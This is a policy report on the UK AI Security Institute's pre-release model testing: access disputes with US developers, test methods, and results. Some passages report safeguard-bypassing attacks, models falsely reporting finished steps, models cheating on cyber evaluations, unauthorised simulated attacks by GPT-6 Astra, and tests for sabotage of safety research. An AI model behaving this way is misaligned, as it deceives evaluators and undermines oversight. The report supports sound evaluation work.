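Secrecy makes such gaps hard to see. The Commons committee had wanted the government to name companies that refused access. More than a year and a half later, in January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, answering that the government did not give a running commentary on the models it tested.

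Companies also had a political reason to volunteer. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) connected their growing closeness to the testing bodies with an effort to avoid strict American and British rules. The tests can still be useful, but companies may volunteer only as long as they fear regulation.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a legal duty to provide access would make companies less candid. There is little evidence yet, because the EU's enforcement powers are so new. Voluntary and legally required access can also be combined. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as a fixed number of days with a finished model, and leave companies and testers to agree on any deeper access. This would address critics' concern that a company can refuse altogether, while preserving most of the trust that supporters of voluntary access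 value.

### Access lost and regained in 2026

The voluntary system produced its most impressive result with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Indian Express reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. On 15 April two ministers warned company leaders about the new generation of models in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also received Fable, a related Anthropic model, before its release.

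Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, five months after the first Mythos, for approved partners only, all of them American. The institute did not get to test it before release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing, but Politico had earlier reported the same about Claude 3.

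The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in writing to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every leading developer's models.

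On 7 September the committee's chair complained that a meeting with the institute, requested in July, was still unconfirmed after almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute's agreements with companies are largely private, so such meetings are among the few ways Parliament can check how the agreements are working.

**The reported American request.** The reason for Anthropic's decision is much less certain. The Financial Times, citing an unnamed government source, reported that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold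 models from British testers* noted that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official.

The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes the official calling it "our policy with every new frontier model". If the official's account is right, the White House was asking to go first and had not banned British testing, which would be compatible with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra.

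A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was probably made, since unnamed officials in both governments vouched for it. But OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government's statement neither confirmed nor denied the request. Anthropic had said publicly only that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access. It is therefore reasonable to infer that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House had asked it to, but this remains an inference.

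On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision on Britain's access to unreleased models. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then AI minister, said on the record that Britain had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He told reporters he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation.

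He gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon as his example of a model that the institute was testing. Neither Politico nor the Telegraph had named Google as a recipient of the American request, so his example did not show that Anthropic or OpenAI had resumed sharing. Ministers had also never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express pointed out, although the government was now announcing that the problem was over.

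*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. The institute had already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, so the practical effect probably lasted longer.

Firmer evidence about OpenAI came in December. The institute published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The version tested lacked the public model's safeguards against cyber-attack, so OpenAI was again giving the institute one of the most sensitive kinds of access.

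### Would a British law have prevented it?

A statute could deal with a company that prefers not to cooperate, but in September the obstacle was reportedly the companies' own government. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The department used its power to control exports of sensitive technology, according to the Brennan Center, an American legal institute. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Access returned only after weeks of negotiation.

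If a British law had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5 for testing while that order was in force, the company would have had to break American law to comply. Anthropic has its headquarters and most of its business in the United States, so it would almost certainly have followed the American order and accepted the British penalty.

Britain's usual means of pressure would have been weak too. A country can make testing a condition of selling a model to its citizens and businesses, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to any British organisation, so a law that covered only models on the British market would not have applied. A broader law might have applied, but ministers would have had little way to enforce it except by restricting the company's other products, which British firms and public services were using.

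The September case differed in that the White House reportedly made a request rather than issuing an order. A company with a legal duty in Britain would have had a good reason to decline. The US government would then have had to give way or impose formal controls on a close ally, which it might have hesitated to do. A British statute could therefore have made the interruption less likely, though it could not have ruled it out. Such a statute would have more force over Google DeepMind, because its London headquarters gives Britain more to regulate, but its parent company is also American.

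The US government's influence over releases had also been growing in other ways. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC later reported that the government would have to approve the companies' lists of partners for their cyber models. A White House official disputed this and called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

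Narayan credited Britain's regained access to talks with American officials and developers, including a gathering hosted by King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the result would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A written agreement between the two governments could set a time limit for American reviews, after which companies would be free to share their models. Without a limit, British testers could lose weeks whenever the Americans fell behind. Such delays are a practical concern because the American institute was still very small and had no permanent director in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

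## What did the first tests measure, and what did they find?

Under their agreements with developers, institutes usually had only a short time with a new model, so they had to choose tests they could finish before its release. In its first year, the British institute combined automated tests, expert red teaming and human uplift studies. The automated tests were the quickest and produced nearly all the results that the British and American institutes published in 2024.

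### Three ways of testing a model

In an automated test, software sends a model many questions or tasks and scores the replies. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but open questions reveal more about what a model knows. For open questions, experts write a marking guide and a second language model marks the answers. The researchers check the second model's marks against those of human experts, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024).

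Some automated tests also give the model tools. The software sends it a task, a list of the tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes an action, such as running a short program, and the software runs it in a closed environment and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model solves the task or reaches the step limit. Tests of hacking ability are often "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The string is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the answer.

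Expert red teams test models by hand. An expert may check whether the model can help with each step of a defined scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model gets. Experts notice things that a fixed set of questions would not reveal. But their time is expensive, and they usually try each scenario only once.

A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a harmless task that resembles a harmful one. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only existing tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do. If 10 of 50 people complete the task with a search engine and 20 of 50 complete it with the model, the model has doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%. A question set cannot measure this, because a model may answer many questions correctly and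 still be little use to a novice who does not know what to ask.

Uplift studies are slow, and UK AISI thought it impractical to run one for every risk. It had some under way by May 2024 but did not include any in the results it published that month. In November both institutes still listed such studies as future work.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A model may fail a task and then solve it on the next try, because its output is partly random. Evaluators therefore repeat each task. They can report pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeed, or pass@N, the share of tasks solved at least once in N attempts.

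The US and UK institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges.

- Claude solved 8 challenges every time, 5 some of the time and 27 never.
- It succeeded in 106 of the 400 attempts, so its pass@1 was 106/400, or 26.5%.
- It solved 13 of the 40 challenges at least once, so its pass@10 was 13/40, or 32.5%.

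The gap comes from the five challenges that Claude solved only sometimes. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. Claude solved one of these challenges in two of ten attempts, which suggests *p* is about 0.2. Its chance of solving that challenge at least once would then be 20% with one attempt, 49% with three and 89% with ten.

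Pass@10 is the better guide to the danger when attackers can see at once whether an attempt has worked and lose nothing by failing, because they can keep trying, but pass@1 is better if the first failure would alert the defenders. The choice of measure can also change which model looks more capable. The best comparison model solved 35% of the challenges at least once, slightly more than Claude, but none of the comparison models succeeded in a larger share of attempts than Claude did.

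### The results of May 2024

The British institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. It had tested five publicly available large language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to name the models or the companies. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the tests or tell which companies had weaker safeguards.

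The table gives the design of each part, as set out in UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*.

| Area | Material | Attempts | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Over 600 private questions | Average of five runs | Human experts |
| Cyber security | 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students, 10 private ones | Three, with one success enough | The challenge's intended level |
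| Autonomous tasks | Mostly software tasks | Ten for each version of a short task, five for a long one | The time a human expert would need |
| Safeguards | Public and private sets of harmful questions | One, or the most compliant answer of five | The same model without an attack |

The chemistry and biology questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the use of robots or outside laboratories to automate biological work. Some were phrased as a novice might ask them and contained a misconception the model had to notice, while others were phrased as an expert in a narrow field might ask them. People with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same sets. They could search the web and spend up to an hour on each one.

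Most of the models did about as well as these experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker. Purple did better than the experts at proposing ideas in advanced biology. Some models made up software function names when writing code for laboratory robots.

The human comparison was fairly limited because only two or three experts answered each question in three of the four areas. The automated marker accepted wrong answers less than 1% of the time, but its judgments about which answers were partly right often differed from people's. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the marker's agreement with the human experts was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the experts themselves.

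These tests also measured only knowledge, and someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. UK AISI said its questions had focused on retrieving knowledge and that it was developing tests of longer scientific planning.

**Cyber security.** The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. They could sometimes analyse files in the university set but made no progress on its other types of problem. Challenges involving encryption were the hardest.

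The solutions to public challenges may be in a model's training data, so the institute wrote its ten private challenges as a check. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the public answers, although ten challenges are too few to be sure.

**Autonomous tasks.** Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a computer, would take a human expert less than an hour. Long tasks, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks.

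The models often made small coding errors on short tasks. On long ones, they began with good plans but did not test their work enough or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing steps they had not finished.

The institute also compared its scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools) with others on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Its version scored 25%, seven points below the leader on the public ranking and one point above the next best. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the scaffolding.

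**Safeguards.** The institute reported safeguard results for four of the five models. When researchers asked harmful questions directly, the models mostly refused, although Green complied with up to 28% of the questions in the private set. The researchers then prepared one fairly basic attack for each model, using only the access available to an ordinary paying developer. They refined the attacks on a small group of questions and tested them on others. When the researchers used these attacks and tried each question five times, every model complied at least once with almost every question.

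A model that complies may still give a useless answer, so the researchers also applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects. The models' accuracy did not fall much. Their vulnerability to the attacks was the clearest finding of the exercise, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a model that fails at a hacking task may still have the ability.

UK AISI called the results a snapshot and warned that people might use the models in ways its tests had not anticipated. It also sent each developer the detailed findings for its own model.

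### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes published their first report together on 19 November 2024, and this time they named the model. It covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". Their second report covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

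Both reports compared the new model with models already available. The Claude report used Claude's June version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The o1 report used those three and the upgraded Claude. The table shows the main cyber scores, all for ten attempts.

| Cyber tasks | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
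| UK institute: "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK institute: "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |

The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. It defined a technical non-expert as someone with some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cyber security, such as a software engineer, and an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience. The o1 report gives two figures for o1 on apprentice-level tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the main text. There were only 13 of these tasks, so the difference is about one task.

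The American institute used Cybench, a public set of challenges from professional-level competitions. The competition organisers had recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Neither Claude nor o1 solved any challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

British testers also repeated tasks that Claude had failed, giving it hints or correcting it along the way to see how much help it needed. In one task, Claude consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not complete the central part even with extra guidance. Specialists from the US institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency read records of o1's attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

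Both reports give a standard error, which estimates how much a score might have changed if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. Claude scored 26.5% on single attempts, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. By the usual rule of two standard errors either way, its success rate on challenges of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 40%.

In the American tests, o1's lead of ten points was only slightly larger than the standard error of either score. But all the models attempted the same 40 challenges, and o1 solved every one that any comparison model had solved, plus three more, so the evidence that it was stronger on these challenges is better than the error bars suggest. All three extra challenges were about cryptography, so the lead may not have extended to other kinds of hacking.

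Scores also changed when an institute repeated a test. On single attempts at Cybench, the upgraded Claude scored 26.5% in the November report and 29.8% in the December one. Small differences between models in these tables therefore mean very little.

The American institute tested Claude on five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology lab work. Claude did worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and planning how to copy pieces of DNA. It matched them on reading tables and did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences, where it could write and run programs. Without those tools, it did much worse on the sequences. The American institute also tested o1, without tools, and it did worse than the experts on everything except tables. The British institute tested both models on biology too but kept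 its findings private.

The American institute tested Claude's software skills by asking it to improve nine machine-learning programs. The scale ran from 0% for the starting version to 100% for the best human result. Claude scored 57% and the best comparison model just under 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude scored 66% on the British institute's software tasks, two points more than its predecessor. Its lead was bigger in general reasoning, where it scored 47% and GPT-4o scored 35%.

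Only the Claude report covered safeguards. UK AISI tested the upgraded model with an attack it had developed against the June version, without adapting it. On a public set of harmful questions, the upgraded model complied 78% of the time on the first attempt, and with 98% of the questions at least once in five attempts. The attack hardly affected the model's accuracy on difficult science questions. US AISI and UK AISI noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models.

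In describing their method, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say only that they had "a limited period of access" to o1 before its release, the same words they had used about Claude. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their software and ran the full set of tests, then found remaining faults, made more changes and ran everything again. UK AISI concluded that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber security abilities.

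### Did the tests change any release?

No company is publicly known to have changed or delayed a release because of the 2024 tests. The institutes shared their first findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each model came out, so both companies could have acted on them. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of the company's work with outside experts.

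The results gave the companies little reason to delay release. In most areas the new models were only slightly ahead of models already available, or not clearly ahead. The weak safeguards were a more serious finding, but rival models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic may also have made small, unannounced changes, since the institutes had tested a pre-release version.

OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5 in 2025 are a clearer example of tests having an effect. The British institute had tested particular defences, which engineers could fix before the launch, whereas a score on a general hacking benchmark does not show a developer what to change.

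### Inspect

The most widely shared product of this work was Inspect, a program the British institute built to run its evaluations. The institute released it in May 2024 as open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Inspect handles the parts that most tests have in common. It sends prompts to a model, manages longer conversations, gives the model tools, and scores the results, with a second model if necessary. Researchers can then run a test on several models without rewriting this code for each one.

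The American institute quickly adopted Inspect, adapting both Cybench and its machine-learning tasks to run on it for the joint tests. According to the AI Safety Institute, other governments and some of the leading developers were also using Inspect by November 2024. The AI Safety Institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations that month. The AI Security Institute began publishing more of its internal research software in June 2026.

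Companies are more likely to take an institute's results seriously if they already know the software it uses. Other governments can also start testing without paying engineers to build a system. But shared software does not by itself make scores comparable, because testers still choose their own tasks, instructions and number of attempts. The two institutes used different cyber challenges even when they tested the same model.

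### The "early lessons" of October 2024

After almost a year of testing, the British institute set out what it had learned and which problems it had not solved. Much of the document is about time. A developer may be only days from a launch when testing begins, so UK AISI was trying out three levels of testing:

- Light testing is automated and takes one to two weeks including checks and a report. It covers many areas but gives low confidence that the testers have seen the best a model can do.
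- Standard testing takes another one to two weeks. Researchers adapt their methods to the model by hand, develop new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some expert red teaming.
- Elevated testing takes several weeks, with full red teaming and sometimes an uplift study.

A worrying or surprising result at one level of testing would lead to the next. The plan depended on the light tests catching every model that needed a closer look, and the institute did not yet know when they would miss one. The full sequence also took longer than many developers allowed. One option was to do most of the testing on an earlier model very similar to the final one, but nobody had worked out how similar the two needed to be.

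Before receiving a model, the institute's researchers also wrote down their methods, their scoring rules and the kind of claims they expected to make, and they drafted the report. This practice, called preregistration, saves time and makes it harder to wait for the results and then choose whichever measure gives the most striking one. The researchers tuned their tools on separate tasks from those used for the final score, since tuning on the final tasks would make a model look better than it is.

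Deciding what a score meant was harder, since a hacking score of 36% is not enough to tell whether anyone is in danger. The institute had begun to map the steps from an ability to a real harm and to define capability thresholds, meaning abilities that should trigger a particular response. It hoped to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. Without such thresholds, it could use its 2024 results to describe a model and compare it with others, but not to determine whether the model was too dangerous to release.

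This is one reason the AI Safety Institute refused to approve models. It considered the science too new for evaluations to work as certification. In its first-year review, the institute wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates". The joint reports include a similar warning.

Even without a certificate, a company can benefit from truthfully announcing that a government institute tested its model, because many readers will take this as approval. The disclaimers are correct, but people who see only the announcement will not read them.

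### What tests of a model alone can miss

Critics have objected to the testing method as well as to particular results. Three days before the May update, the Ada Lovelace Institute questioned the focus on evaluating models, Computer Weekly reported. Where a model is used matters because one that gives sound general information about medicines could still do harm in an app that patients treat as a doctor, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

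Tests may also understate what a model can do. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the June version of that model, Zach Stein-Perlman inferred from Anthropic's description that the British institute had received only shallow access. He argued that a tester with shallow access could easily miss a dangerous ability that users would later find with much more time and better methods.

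The institutes' own reports support him. Claude performed better after the British testers fixed two faults in their cyber tools. The joint tests also cost much less than paying people to do the same tasks, so an attacker willing to spend more on a model might get better results from it. UK AISI accepted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the limits of a model's abilities.

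A test can be useful even if it understates a model's ability, because it establishes a minimum. If a model completes a hacking task in a closed environment, it has at least that much skill, and better tools can only make it more dangerous. But a model's failure at a task doesn't prove that it is safe, as the institutes repeatedly warned.

Another reply is that developers may build thousands of products on one model, and nobody can test them all before the model comes out. A weakness in the model's safeguards may affect many of those products at once, so it makes sense to test the safeguards first. The British institute also never meant to rely on automated tests alone. It used them to decide where it needed red teaming and uplift studies, which more closely resemble real use.

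These replies are convincing for severe misuse, where the main question is how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. They are much weaker for everyday harms, which depend on who uses a product and how much they trust it. The replies also support only modest claims. A government that wants to know whether a medical chatbot is safe has to test it with patients and doctors, even if the underlying model has performed well.

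Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may find a way to get the score without doing the task. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating of this kind in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Automatic scoring does not reliably detect cheating, so people have to read at least some of the records, which reduces the speed advantage of automated tests.

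### From single challenges to a whole network

Many of the 2024 tests soon became too easy for the best models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, on average, the best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time by the end of 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete a task that would normally require more than ten years of experience. It also found that success on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

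Safeguards had also improved, but testers could still bypass them in every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The institute needed harder tests, and by April 2026 these included simulated attacks with many steps. That month, UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on these simulations and further progress on capture-the-flag challenges. The model completed one simulation, a 32-step attack on a computer network, in 3 of 10 attempts. In October 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed all eight tasks in planning and carrying out attacks that required apprentice-level skill or above.

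A long simulation partly addresses the objection to isolated tests, because the model has to choose a route, remember what it has found and recover from mistakes. Small error rates also add up over many steps. A model would need to succeed about 96% of the time at each step to finish 32 steps in 30% of attempts, assuming every step had the same chance of success and the model could not go back. Real attempts are less rigid, but the calculation shows why skill at single challenges is weak evidence that a model can complete a whole attack.

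Ten attempts are too few to measure the model's success rate precisely. Three successes would not be surprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But an attacker with a 30% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real network and whether defenders would stop the attacker after the first failure.

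The AI Security Institute now also tests what models do without being asked. In April 2026 it described how it checks whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Most of the 2024 tests would not have detected this behaviour, because they measured how much a model could help a person who wanted to cause harm.

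## How did the institutes work together across borders?

The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 grew out of an agreement that the British and American governments signed on 1 April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Gina Raimondo signed it for the United States and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, signed it for Britain. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) says the institutes intended to develop an "interoperable programme of work".

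Interoperable systems can work together without being identical, and here the term covered common methods, software and procedures for evaluating models. The institutes also planned to run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. They would share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. The contracts mattered because a company could give one institute access to its model on condition that the institute didn't share the results.

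The two institutes shared software and findings more than tests. Working on separate tasks let them cover more in a few weeks, but it remained unclear whether the teams would have got the same score from the same test. A three-country exercise that autumn showed that their scores would often have differed.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

Seven weeks after the British and American agreement, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The leaders wanted to develop an international network and listed steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. They set no budget, timetable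 or decision-making procedure.

Germany and Italy did not become founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes. In September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the last founding member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Members evidently did not need to have an institute, because neither Kenya nor Australia had said whether it would create one.

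The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (nine countries and the EU) first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, in a meeting chaired by the American institute. AI developers, academics and civil society groups also took part. The members agreed on four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They qualified their plans in every area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share anything in particular (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

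The meeting had three tracks: synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. Members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but they did not agree on how much risk was too much. All the funding was linked to the synthetic content track. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* puts the total at more than $11 million from governments and philanthropies.

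| Funder | Pledge | Period or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | One fiscal year, for AI work in partner countries that included synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship on the research agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year | Four years |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year | No end date given |
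| AI Safety Fund, backed by developers and philanthropies | $1 million | Safeguards |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 2025 |

South Korea made the largest pledge, $7.2 million over four years, but the headline total includes only one year of it. Counting all four years would bring the total to nearly $17 million. No funder offered money for tests of weapons or hacking abilities, and the network got no common budget. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, so it is doubtful that the United States paid its full share.

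### One model, three scores

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They chose fairly easy tests because they wanted to study the process, and met every week to compare notes. The results are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

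| Team | School maths problems | Reading comprehension (F1) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% at first) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

All three teams had given the model eight worked examples for the maths problems and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US had used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the text. If a model reached the length limit before stating its final answer, it got no marks, even if its reasoning was good. Once the teams had aligned these settings,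 Singapore's score was almost the same as the US score.

The reading test was different because nobody needed to correct anything. It includes questions that the given text cannot answer, to see whether the model will invent something. Its score, F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference answer's words that the model gives:

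F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference answer has three words and the model gives a six-word answer that contains all of them. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.67. This correct but wordy answer loses a third of its marks, so an instruction to be brief can raise the score even if the model is no more capable. The teams deliberately wrote different instructions to see how much they affected the score, and the American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. o1 beat the best older model by about the same margin in the American hacking tests. Anyone comparing two models tested by different institutes could easily mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in ability.

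The teams concluded that they should write down their methods before testing, share their code, and report the range of scores that different instructions produced. The American team also ran a test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages, then agents

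The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members translated or checked prompts dealing with privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used another model to grade the answers. Speakers of each language in the member countries then checked the grades.

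The automatic grades looked similar across most languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute that had relied on the automatic grader could have concluded that a model's safeguards worked equally well everywhere. The human check had weaknesses too. It covered only one run in each language, some languages had very few reviewers, and reviewers of the same language could disagree about what counted as a harmful answer.

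For the cyber part, the UK ran Cybench and a French set of challenges on Mistral Large, partly in Japanese and Korean translation. The members had agreed on the instructions in advance, so they avoided much of the investigation that the first exercise had required.

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the network published it in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Nine members took part, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among them.

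Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases. In the earlier exercise, where models only answered questions, the highest rates of safe behaviour reached about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were too lenient for most languages.

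In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two hacking benchmarks on two open models. They began with identical settings, and then each team varied different ones:

- More randomness in the output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other.
- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.
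- Faults in the test environment turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

The exercises gave governments little new information about the most advanced models, and the members had not expected them to. They were more useful as training. Kenya wrote new tasks, South Korea analysed records of hacking attempts, and France contributed its own cyber challenges. None of them needed special access to a company's models to do this. The lessons also came from real disagreements over scores, which makes them more convincing than general advice to be careful.

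### Why a scientific report was easier to agree on than thresholds

While the institutes were learning to compare results, a separate project collected what scientists already knew. At the Bletchley summit, governments had commissioned the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the British institute supplied the secretariat. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's website, compares it to the reports of the UN's climate panel, which also summarise existing research. The report's writers presented their first findings at the Seoul summit, and a full edition followed in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report.

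Governments made a more ambitious promise at Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 nations and the EU would set "red lines" on AI risk, meaning shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without mitigation. CFG expected governments to confirm the thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025 and warned that nobody yet knew how to design them. The Paris summit did not produce any.

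The report was easier to produce because it could use published research and did not need companies' secrets. Where experts disagreed, it could describe both views. A government could endorse the summary and still choose its own policy.

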